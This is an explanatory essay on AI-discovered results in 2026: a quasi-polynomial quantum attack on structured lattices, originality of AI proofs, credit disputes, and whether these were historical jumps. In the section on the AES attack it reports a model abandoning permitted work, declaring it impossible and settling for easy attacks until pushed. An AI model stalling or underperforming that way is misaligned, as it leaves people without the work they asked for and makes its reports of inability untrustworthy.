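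The noisy equations can serve as a public key. To send a 0, the sender adds some of them together. For example, adding both equations gives 81s + 67t ≈ 10. To send a 1, the sender also adds 50 to the right-hand side, which makes it 60. The recipient, who knows s and t, calculates the left-hand side and checks whether it is close to the right-hand side or about 50 away. To anyone else, both messages look like random numbers. ML-KEM is more elaborate but works on the same principle.

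### What structure saves, and what it risks

In an unstructured lattice scheme, every coefficient in the equations is random, so a system of 256 equations in 256 unknowns has 65,536 random coefficients. In a structured scheme, only the first equation's 256 coefficients are chosen at random. Each later equation uses the coefficients of the one before it, shifted by one place, with the last coefficient moved to the front and its sign changed. This makes the system far shorter to write down and much faster to compute with.

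ML-KEM and ML-DSA build their lattices, called module lattices, out of several such blocks. The three versions of ML-KEM have two, three and four blocks in each row, hence the names ML-KEM-512, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024.

Even with this saving, lattices need more data than the elliptic curves they replace. Setting up a key takes 2,272 bytes with ML-KEM-768 and 64 bytes with the common elliptic-curve method X25519, according to Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025). FrodoKEM, the best-known unstructured scheme, needs about 31,400 bytes at the same security level, roughly 14 times as much as ML-KEM. FrodoKEM sends a short seed from which the other side regenerates the random coefficients. Without the seed, its public key would take up nearly two megabytes.

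Using the extra bytes avoids a pattern that an attacker might exploit. A pattern of this general kind had already proved a weakness in HAWK in July. The structure had not seemed to weaken ML-KEM or ML-DSA, because the most practical attacks on lattice schemes essentially ignore it and treat a structured lattice as if it were unstructured, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. NIST adopted ML-KEM and ML-DSA in 2024 after an eight-year open competition, and most of the traffic Cloudflare handles now uses ML-KEM, according to the company's *ml dsa will have to do*. Falcon, which NIST is standardising as FN-DSA, also uses structured lattices.

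### The four papers

News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude discovered the results and that AI models wrote the accompanying machine-checked proofs. Anthropic gave drafts to outside cryptographers two weeks before publication. Their technical verdict is in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry.

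The running time of the main paper's algorithm depends on the size of each block, n, which is 256 in the example above, and the number of blocks, k. For a fixed k, the time grows like n^(log n), apart from a constant in the exponent. This growth is quasi-polynomial, while cryptographers had expected something much closer to exponential.

So if a structured scheme's blocks were enlarged to make it safer, its resistance to quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The algorithm works on some versions of structured learning with errors where the block size is a power of two, as in all three standards. It does not work on unstructured lattices.

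The other three papers, by contrast, support the security of schemes based on unstructured lattices. The theory behind these schemes dates to 2005, when Oded Regev proved that anyone who could solve random instances of learning with errors could also use a quantum computer to find fairly short vectors in every lattice, even the hardest. An attacker therefore can't count on the random instances in a cryptographic scheme being easy. CIRG judges that Anthropic's other findings strengthen the theoretical foundation for unstructured schemes and counts them as meaningful evidence that these schemes can withstand quantum computers.

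Anthropic also reported that it found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or not, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. How reassuring this is depends on how much effort went into the search. Steven Galbraith, a mathematician at the University of Auckland quoted by News Wire, points out that Anthropic has not disclosed how long the project ran or how much computation it used. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems held up and how much effort went into each.

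### Why the standards still hold

The algorithm needs a far larger quantum computer than any that exists. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) reports Cloudflare's estimate that the algorithm would need at least billions of logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer. Today's machines have thousands of qubits, most of them too error-prone to count as logical qubits. Breaking the older public-key schemes would take far fewer qubits, so CIRG advises against delaying the move to the new standards.

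Even with such a machine, the attack would be far too slow to use. CIRG concluded, on assumptions that favour the attacker, that it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. ML-KEM produces a 256-bit key, so an attacker could try every possible key in at most 2^256 attempts. Like the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the new algorithm is worse than exhaustive search on any input that people actually use.

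Neither standard has lost any bits of security, because that measure depends only on the best known attack. The title Anthropic gave the main paper begins with "Galactic", a term for algorithms that are faster than the alternatives only on inputs too large to arise in practice.

Another limitation is that the speed-up comes from making the blocks larger, whereas ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep every block at 256 and become stronger by adding more blocks. In CIRG's formula, the exponent is log n multiplied by some power of k, so each additional block makes the attack much slower. If that power were simply k itself, doubling the number of blocks would square the attack's running time. FN-DSA uses larger blocks for higher security, but Ryan notes that its sizes, 512 and 1,024, are also much smaller than the attack requires. He adds that the size of the errors and the range of numbers in the arithmetic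 strongly affect whether an attack succeeds, so cryptographers should reassess each standard separately.

### How worried to be about structure

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew the boldest conclusion, writing in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that the structured problems behind the standards "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". He conceded that the algorithm's constants make it impractical but added that constants very often improve. When NIST chose these schemes in 2022, he asked why it didn't accept larger keys in return for a problem less likely to be solvable by a clever algorithm, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

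Anthropic's own assessment was milder. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the results lower the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices and are a "limited signal" that someone may find weaknesses in future. Anthropic still rates ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available. It tried to extend the method into a practical threat and failed.

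Aaronson and Anthropic agree about what the algorithm can do today but disagree about how much an initial advance tells us about later attacks. Aaronson wrote his post on the morning of November 30, when he knew little more than the paper's title. After reading the paper, he added an update, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. He noted that the computation required also grows exponentially with a power of the number of blocks, so the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce that growth.

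This substantially qualifies Aaronson's original conclusion. The conclusion still holds for a scheme with one block, since a problem with a quasi-polynomial algorithm isn't considered hard, but it doesn't yet follow for schemes that gain strength by adding blocks.

We also can't count on the constants improving enough. Matrix multiplication methods with an exponent below 2.38 have existed since around 1990, and nobody uses them. The attack on ML-KEM-512 takes more than 2^1000 operations and would need to take fewer than about 2^200 to compete with older attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. CIRG had already used AI models to optimise the attack before estimating how many operations it needs, so the easiest optimisations probably aren't enough. The group still expects improvements in the near future and says the open question is whether they will make real systems any easier to break.

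Aaronson argues more convincingly for larger keys than for alarm. Governments and hospitals need some records to stay secret for decades, so an extra 29 kilobytes when a connection opens is a small burden for them. It is a much larger one for a company that handles billions of short connections a day. Standardising alternatives is another way to hedge. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, notes that NIST has already picked HQC, a scheme built on different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM. CIRG wants NIST to standardise further designs, even if they are less efficient.

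CIRG mentions a separate group of recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer. They use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and run in slightly subexponential time. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives an attack of this type. Its title page names ChatGPT as the author, "with a lot of prompting" from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The paper depends on a theorem from the refutation and claims no practical attack, because the inputs would have to be astronomically large. These attacks don't threaten any current key either, but together with Anthropic's paper they somewhat weakened the theoretical security of structured lattices against both quantum and ordinary computers within about a month.

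### Two human claims that went further

People had twice claimed much stronger quantum algorithms for lattice problems. In *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024), posted on April 10, 2024, the cryptographer Yilei Chen claimed a quantum algorithm that solves learning with errors in polynomial time when the errors are small enough compared with the range of numbers in the arithmetic. By Regev's theorem, this would have given a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in all lattices. It wouldn't have broken ML-KEM, whose errors are too large for it, but it would have removed much of the reason to trust lattice-based encryption.

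The paper was long and technical, and Chen was a respected specialist, so cryptographers took it seriously. Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in the ninth step of the algorithm. Chen said he did not know how to fix it, so the claim no longer held.

The second claim came from Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services, whose 1994 quantum algorithm had helped inspire Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers. On July 31, 2026, he presented a preliminary draft titled *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026). In this problem, a quantum computer receives many quantum states, each combining two numbers that differ by the same hidden amount, and must find that amount. Regev had shown years earlier that a suitable algorithm for this problem would also solve lattice problems. Simon's claim therefore covered unstructured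 lattices, as Chen's had.

Press coverage was fairly careful. The Quantum Insider's *Amazon Researcher Claims Quantum Algorithm Could Challenge PQC Foundations* called Simon's result early work and said that, even if correct, it would not be an immediate attack on systems in use. In *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, the blogger fprox examined which standards would be at risk, and later added "(update: No!)" to the title. Meanwhile, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved an impossibility theorem that is an obstacle to Simon's approach. They know of no meaningful way around it, although they don't claim that none exists. Simon posted a revised version on October 8 with a note on their result, but they have not withdrawn the theorem, and his claim has not been established.

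The June argument that HAWK keys could be broken in polynomial time was the third such claim to fail. Three cases are too few for a reliable failure rate, but they are a good reason not to abandon a scheme in the first week after a claim appears. Chen's and Simon's claims failed even though both are distinguished researchers with the expertise to get such a result right.

Anthropic's claim is more modest than any of these, since it is quasi-polynomial and covers only some structured lattices. It also came with machine-checked proofs, so an unnoticed error in one step is not the main worry. Some early news reports overstated the result, announcing that AI had cracked advanced encryption, which led Galbraith to call it "over-hyped". Reporters could have avoided that mistake without checking the proof, by asking which lattices the theorem covers, what sort of computer the algorithm requires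 and how large the keys must be before it helps.

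## How original are the results, and how much did people contribute?

A proof can be correct and still contain no new idea. To judge how original AI's results are, it helps to separate four grades of novelty:

- **Retrieval** is finding an answer that somebody has already published.
- **Thoroughness** is applying known tools further or more carefully than anyone had before.
- **Combination** is joining tools that nobody had joined.
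- **Invention** is introducing a new concept.

One proof can involve several of these at once.

### Retrieval and thoroughness

In the best-known case of AI retrieving existing results, Kevin Weil announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found papers with solutions he did not know about. Bloom marks a problem "open" when he is unaware of a solution, so finding a forgotten paper is enough to change its status to solved.

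In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, points out that one of them, number 397, had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows that the problem was easier than its "open" label suggested, though the model may have worked out the answer itself rather than copied it.

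The attack on HAWK came mostly from thoroughness. Cryptographers already had most of what it required, but they hadn't looked hard enough for a symmetry they could exploit. According to Anthropic, two of its AI agents investigated the key idea. One dismissed it as infeasible, but the other found a way to use it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that the attack worked. An expert working alone could easily have dismissed the idea too.

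The originality of the attack on seven-round AES is harder to judge. The attack saves work mainly through a new way to compute a fingerprint of some intermediate data. This fingerprint, which the model named the Möbius Bridge, is the same for all 256 possibilities that attackers previously had to try. Anthropic describes the attack as an extension of a long line of research, so the fingerprint is a new part of an existing method. It would be more important if cryptanalysts found uses for it against other ciphers.

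### Combination

OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which is about points on a flat surface, by using number systems from a distant subject, algebraic number theory. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that experts called the method "clever" and "elegant". Liu writes that many mathematicians think the novelty of the method makes the result worthy of a top journal.

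The widest survey of novelty so far is Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which examined 38 of the 372 groups of manuscripts in OpenAI's October release. Xie chose groups that addressed prominent problems and graded the main techniques in each as new, a new combination, incremental or unclear. Xie repeatedly found established theorems applied in unfamiliar settings. For example, one manuscript proves that there is no consistent way of averaging over Thompson's group F, a much-studied infinite group. It relies on a 1983 theorem about maps that move every point by at least a fixed distance. The proof that excludes zeros of the zeta function with real part above 7/8 draws on a theory from 1977.

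These grades are provisional. Claude Fable 5.1 made the first assessments, and "new" means only that its search found no precedent. Some entries had no fresh literature search. A missed precedent would make a device look more original than it is, so the survey probably overstates originality.

The Yang–Mills proof probably belongs here too, because it builds on the earlier work that OpenAI had not properly credited. However, Douglas and colleagues did not grade the proof's novelty.

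Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices has a possible human forerunner. In *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*, Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025) studied a problem related to the one Daniel Simon tackled, but in theirs each quantum state can combine a run of evenly spaced numbers instead of just two. Their algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, as Anthropic's does, but it needs a quasi-polynomial number of quantum states. The known translation from learning with errors supplies only a polynomial number, so the algorithm does not break learning with errors.

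Bai and colleagues also said that they did not yet know of a version of their problem that corresponds to structured lattices, so even if Anthropic's work drew on theirs, it had to add a substantial step. Similar running times are not enough to show that one result came from the other.

### Invention

Xie graded several devices "new". One is a lemma from a manuscript which proves that circuits with three layers of logic gates need a very large number of gates for a particular task. Xie then used the lemma to prove something the manuscript did not, a lower bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers. This is better evidence that the idea is valuable than a search that finds no precedent.

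But Xie found no new conjecture or foundational theory in the 38 groups. The most original mathematicians are often remembered for a definition or a question that occupied others for decades. The October manuscripts answer questions that people had already asked, mostly using concepts that people had already defined. This is partly because OpenAI gave the model problems to solve and did not ask it for a theory.

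Nobody can yet say how original the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is, because judging that requires understanding the proof. Alpöge's description of two ideas that might work together suggests that it is a combination.

### Disputes over credit

The most bitter dispute concerns the Navier–Stokes problem. On September 7, 2026, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced that he and Alpöge had solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without friction. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof the next day. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress during the previous week and adopted their method.

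Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this. He said that the company's model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means and that OpenAI had not used the pair's prompts, model or proof. He also said that the Navier–Stokes proof, which does use a method similar to the pair's, dated from the weekend before the announcement. By Buckmaster's account, the news had already reached OpenAI by then, so influence is possible, but the timing does not prove it.

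Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, adds that Buckmaster and Alpöge did part of their work with Codex, an OpenAI product. On September 11, twenty-five Fields Medal winners signed an open letter that criticised AI laboratories for putting competitive speed ahead of checking results, giving credit and passing on understanding.

Both teams used Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy, which makes the equations break down by letting an outside force act on the fluid. Liu notes that experts expect this version to be much easier than the version without a force. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof for the version without a force, but had not released its numerical part when Liu wrote.

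Researchers made similar complaints after OpenAI's ten results in August, saying that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. Outsiders can rarely test such a suspicion, because nobody can trace an idea through a model's training data and long chains of reasoning.

Missing citations are easier to correct. An October manuscript on electrically charged particles uses a quantity related to one in a 2025 paper by Cheverry and Ibrahim. Xie found that OpenAI's published summary of the model's reasoning cites their work six times, but the manuscript never mentions it. The model had evidently come across their work, so OpenAI could have checked the summary and added the reference.

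### What people still did

For most of these results, people chose the target, built the setup in which the model worked, and judged the output.

The choice of target matters because a model can spend its effort on a question nobody cares about. Akhil Mathew's question led to the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and OpenAI selected the problems behind the October release. Anthropic's researcher picked HAWK while the scheme was still under review, when a discovery could affect whether it became a standard.

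The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. They chose the target and otherwise helped mostly with project management, such as advising on how to keep track of ideas or which software to use for checking. The agents had a workspace where they could run calculations and read published papers.

A good setup can replace human guidance during the work. Liu's example is the Hartshorne conjecture, a statement in geometry that had already been proved, but for which mathematicians wanted a different kind of proof. GPT-6 Astra failed to find one even with an expert guiding it. The same model found one in 20 hours without help when it ran inside Pharos, a system that organises many agents like a research group. Liu helps develop such systems, and the sample is small. Still, the comparison suggests that people need to provide some guidance only once, by building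 it into software they can reuse.

Judging the output remains slow, as the month of checking that followed the AES attack showed.

People can also supply the main ideas and use AI for technical proofs. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) studies a simplified, two-dimensional version of the kind of theory that describes particles. The work came mainly from people, who had the main ideas by February 2026 and later used GPT models to prove seven technical lemmas and propositions. The label "AI-assisted" would not distinguish this paper from one in which a model supplied the central idea.

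### Encouraging a model to attack AES

Anthropic published the messages its researcher sent during the AES work, so that work is the best-documented example of a person influencing a result.

The model gave up at first, reporting that "there's nothing easy to find; this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". The researcher replied that models tend to think the task is impossible, so they don't try and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its agents' instructions, telling them to look for new ideas, and found some improved attacks on six-round AES.

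The researcher asked why it did not try seven rounds, then sent three substantive messages over the next day or so:

1. A few hours later, the model was still trying simple attacks. The researcher told it to work like a top researcher and find new ones.
2. The next morning, it wanted to switch to another cipher. The researcher refused and asked for something worth publishing.
3. That night, the researcher encouraged it again, explaining that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

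Three days later, the model produced the idea for the Möbius Bridge. It had reviewed earlier agents' findings and criticisms, and had proposed and rejected several mathematical transformations before reaching one that worked. It needed a few more days to refine the attack.

The researcher's messages contained no cryptography, so the researcher cannot have supplied the idea. The model was able to find it before anyone encouraged it, but it lacked initiative. It underestimated what it could do, settled for easy attacks and tried to abandon the target.

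It is less clear how much each message mattered. The encouragement also kept the model working longer, and Anthropic did not report a comparison run with the same amount of computation and no encouragement. But the episode is a reason to distrust reports that a model "can't" do something. A failed attempt may show only that the model stopped early, and one sentence in the instructions might change the outcome. A model's lack of initiative is also weak protection against misuse, because a person can encourage the model without understanding the problem.

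### Is it only recombination and brute effort?

Liu describes a group of mathematicians who doubt that AI's present success will last. Some of them argue that a model can only ever recombine what is in its training data. There is considerable support for this argument in the results so far, since the HAWK attack used familiar techniques and many of the October proofs applied an old theorem in a new setting.

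Some of the results also took a great deal of computation. OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. If every agent ran the whole time, that is about 100 years of work for one agent. The model that attacked AES produced a billion tokens, which are word-sized pieces of text. On this view, a company that can afford enough attempts will eventually find a combination that works, and a proof checker will confirm it.

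But effort alone does not explain all the results. By OpenAI's estimate, the average October result took the equivalent of only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Blind search would not get far in that time, because there are about 166 million ways to choose three theorems from a list of 1,000, and working out how they fit together is harder than choosing them. A system that succeeds after a modest number of attempts must have some ability to pick out promising combinations.

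People also do most mathematics by recombining existing ideas. Mathematicians had conjectured a link between two kinds of mathematical object, and Ken Ribet had shown that this link would imply Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles proved the theorem by establishing part of the link, and his proof is still considered original. In the AI cases, experts had missed the combinations even though the ingredients were available. For example, the theorem used for Thompson's group F had been in print for more than 40 years.

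The sceptics are right that no AI result so far has clearly introduced a major new theory. But most published mathematics does not do so either, so this does not show that the AI results are unoriginal.

### What mathematicians made of the autumn proofs

Reactions to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ranged from celebration to rejection. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) mocked the use of "stochastic parrots" as a dismissive term for language models, but many readers missed the irony and complained that he was belittling the models. The mathematician Kit Yates compared the proof to "Move 37", which surprised experts and helped the program AlphaGo win a game in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to look back on the proof as the moment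 they realised AI had overtaken them in mathematics.

By contrast, De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. By that definition, 17 million lines of unread code are not a proof. They still establish that the theorem is true, so the disagreement is about what mathematics is for. Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge himself called his attempt at a readable version an "unreadable travesty of slop".

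The Clay Mathematics Institute took a position between these views. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expected that reaching human understanding would be arduous. The institute intends to keep its unhurried process for assigning credit, which requires both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

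Terence Tao wants mathematicians to give less prestige to being first and more to explaining, checking and improving proofs. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his view that a result should eventually be "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Liu goes further and ranks the person who understands an AI solution and explains it to others above the person who obtained it.

Experts have already begun this work for some results. They have worked through the proof about zeros above 7/8, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). That judgment is better evidence of the proof's value than a Lean check could be, because it comes from someone who had followed the argument.

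### How to test for originality

In the First Proof challenge, eleven mathematicians supplied ten lemmas from their current research, so models could not simply look up the answers. The challenge is a good test of problem solving, but people had already chosen the lemmas and knew they were provable.

Xie's experiment with the circuit lemma suggests also testing whether mathematicians use an AI-made device to prove other theorems. This would measure the device's usefulness directly, though it could take years. One could also ask models to propose conjectures and count how many mathematicians choose to work on them.

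Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more ambitious test, which is whether a model trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration, and mathematicians had long studied the geometry of curved spaces. The central step was to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time, which was a new concept as well as a new combination of existing ideas.

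Success would be strong evidence of invention, provided no later text had slipped into the training data. Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text existed in 1911 than today's models train on, and the model might have had too little to learn from. Asking for a theory in which matter curves space and time would give away the main idea, so a fairer test would pose a puzzle that astronomers already had, such as why Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts.

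## Were these results jumps by historical standards?

Sudden large advances are rare in most technologies but fairly common in cryptanalysis and the theory of algorithms. Individually, AI's 2026 results resemble the larger steps that people took before, but so many within a few months is much more unusual.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship sizes to chess ratings. It found 88 jumps that came at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, but most were in trends so patchy that the jumps may mean little. Only ten events clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and a superconductor found in 1987.

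Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. That share overstates how common such jumps are in technology generally, because AI Impacts picked trends that somebody thought might contain one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* puts the share at four in 50 technologies and suggests that even this may be too high. Large, clear jumps were also rare in any given year, averaging about one per thousand years of a trend's history.

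Jumps are also more common in some types of measure than in others. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 for all other measures. One reason may be that a feature can stay far below what is possible until somebody wants more of it. In 1918, for example, a German gun built to shell Paris from 75 miles away fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building. Some of AI's results could have a similar explanation, since many open problems had received little attention.

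The survey's two AI trends contained no jump of ten years or more. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a single point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

### Smooth in practice, jumpy in theory

Two studies of algorithms seem to disagree about how they improve. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected performance records for logical satisfiability, chess and Go, factoring, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning. Most improved fairly steadily from year to year:

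- Satisfiability programs became 5–15% faster each year in competitions, depending on the type of problem.
- Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades.
- The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades.

Better algorithms contributed between half as much and about as much as better hardware. These are averages, and the gains varied a lot. After two years of progress, some satisfiability problems still took almost as long to solve, while others took a tiny fraction of the time.

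By contrast, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, found that algorithms make "large, but infrequent improvements". They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem. They counted a new method as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case asymptotic running time. Around half of the families barely improved, but 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone replaced an exponential-time method with a polynomial-time one.

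The studies measured different things. A program's speed reflects many small changes to its code and hardware, so it improves fairly smoothly. An asymptotic running time improves only when somebody proves a better one, so it moves in steps. The most famous algorithmic results of 2026 are improvements in asymptotic running time, where a single large step is not unusual.

Sherry and Thompson also checked whether asymptotic improvements increase constant factors. They usually don't, so a better asymptotic running time normally means a faster program. Fast matrix multiplication was their main example of an exception, and the 2026 algorithms for matrices and 3-SAT are also exceptions.

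The pace of the 2026 results is harder to match. The 113 families had about 163 improvements between them, or roughly two a year since 1940. Between October 2 and November 24, 2026, AI lowered the running time for matrix multiplication and 3-SAT and found the first strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, all standard textbook problems. At the historical rate, one would expect about 0.3 improvements in that period. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI chose when to announce its results and the linear programming result may not fit Sherry and Thompson's definition, but three results is still well above that rate.

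### Sudden advances in cryptanalysis before AI

Cryptographers had seen sudden advances long before language models existed.

In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors numbers in polynomial time, far faster in theory than any known method for ordinary computers. But no quantum computer could run it on large numbers, and the factoring record kept rising by about 5.5 digits a year.

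The attack on MD5 had practical effects much sooner. MD5 is a hash function, and many systems used its fingerprints to check that nobody had altered a file. Finding two files with the same fingerprint should have taken about 2^64 operations. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues presented such pairs, using a method that needed only about 2^39. Four years later, other researchers used a related attack to forge a certificate that web browsers would trust. Hans Dobbertin had given a warning in 1996, when he found a serious weakness in part of MD5.

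In 2013 researchers found a quasi-polynomial algorithm for discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic. A discrete logarithm is the exponent x in an equation like 3^x = 13, but in a number system where arithmetic wraps around, which makes x hard to find. Small-characteristic fields are number systems built from a small prime such as 2 or 3, and some encryption schemes used them. The size of the problems researchers could solve also jumped. In 2012 a 923-bit problem took 252 processor cores about 148 days, or nearly 900,000 core-hours. By May 2013 Antoine Joux had solved a 6,168-bit problem in under 550 core-hours. These advances did not affect the more common schemes, which use large primes.

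The most complete collapse was that of SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum encryption, in 2022. Its designers intended its smallest version to have about 128 bits of security. NIST advanced it to a fourth round of evaluation on July 5. On July 30 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on one processor core. The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997.

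AI's published attacks are not larger than these. The attack on HAWK-256 reduced its security from 64 bits to 38, almost exactly the same fall as MD5's, but HAWK-256 was a practice version and MD5 was in use all over the world. HAWK-512 still has 108 bits, while SIKE was left with almost none. Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices resembles the 2013 discrete logarithm result in theory, but it did not let anyone solve a larger problem. (The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found in deployed systems may be more serious, but they have not published them.)

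These four cases are famous because they were dramatic, so we can't use them to estimate how often schemes fail. CryptanalysisBench is a better guide for young schemes, since about a quarter of the schemes in it already had a published practical attack. The failure of a candidate such as HAWK is therefore fairly ordinary.

### The matrix exponent: 1,000 years early, or four

The exponent of matrix multiplication is a good test case because researchers have been lowering it since 1969. Zadeh (2026) lists the records in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*. Strassen's method had an exponent of 2.807355, Coppersmith and Winograd reached 2.375477 in 1990, and the record was 2.371339 by 2024. OpenAI's proof lowered it to 2.25 in October 2026, a fall of 0.121339.

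From 1990 to 2024 the exponent fell by 0.004138, or about 0.000122 a year. At that rate, that fall of 0.121339 would have taken about 1,000 years. The last column of the table subtracts the two years that had passed since 2024.

| Trend used | Average fall per year | Progress in the 2026 step | How early it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2024 | 0.000122 | About 1,000 years | About 1,000 years |
| 1969–2024 | 0.00793 | 15 years | 13 years |
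| 1969–1990 | 0.0206 | 6 years | 4 years |

By AI Impacts' definitions, the same result is a large discontinuity, a moderate one or none at all.

The 1969–1990 trend is the easiest to reject because it would have taken the exponent below 2 in about 2008, which is impossible. The 1969–2024 trend also fits poorly, giving an exponent of about 2.64 for 1990, when the record was already below 2.38. Only the flat trend after 1990 fits the years leading up to the 2026 result, so that result is a large discontinuity by AI Impacts' method.

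However, the flat trend mostly reflects one technique approaching its limit. Strassen introduced this technique, the laser method, in 1986 (*New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal*, Quanta Magazine, 2024). *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) says that every improvement of the past 40 years had used it. But *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online list of open problems, notes that even broad generalisations of the method cannot get below about 2.3078, so OpenAI's proof must have used a different approach. The old trend measured how quickly people were refining the laser method, which was no guide to when someone would find a replacement or how much better it would be.

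Earlier large steps are a better guide to size. Strassen's method lowered the exponent by 0.193 from the schoolbook value of 3. Arnold Schönhage lowered it by 0.258 in 1981, and Coppersmith and Winograd by 0.104 in 1990. The AI result lowered it by 0.121, which is within that range. Schönhage's result came about 92 years ahead of the 1970s trend. So the AI result is a typical size for a major new idea in this field, but it came after 36 years without one.

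AI can also make ordinary progress on the same problem. In August 2026, Dupont and colleagues used the laser method to lower the exponent to 2.371177. About 60% of the gain came from a better optimisation procedure, and the rest came from AlphaEvolve's improvements to that procedure. The total gain of 0.000162 equals about 1.3 years of progress at the 1990–2024 rate, so progress with AI was still slightly behind the old trend less than two months before AI ended that trend. On October 6, four days after OpenAI released its proof, Zadeh improved the laser-method bound by another 0.00002.

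### Did ability jump too?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models improved by six points a year.

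Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, up from the previous high of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. The first reasoning model in Epoch's series scored 136.6, and adding 14 points a year gives about 167 by that date, so Fable 5.2 was about half a year ahead of the trend. That isn't much, particularly as Epoch's margin of error for leading models earlier in the year was about three points either way.

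The size of this jump also depends on the choice of trend. At the older rate of six points a year, scores would have reached 174 in 2031, so Fable 5.2 was nearly five years early by that standard. The larger change in pace came in 2024, two years before the famous proofs.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for such a change in four series: the Capabilities Index, the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For each series, Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later results.

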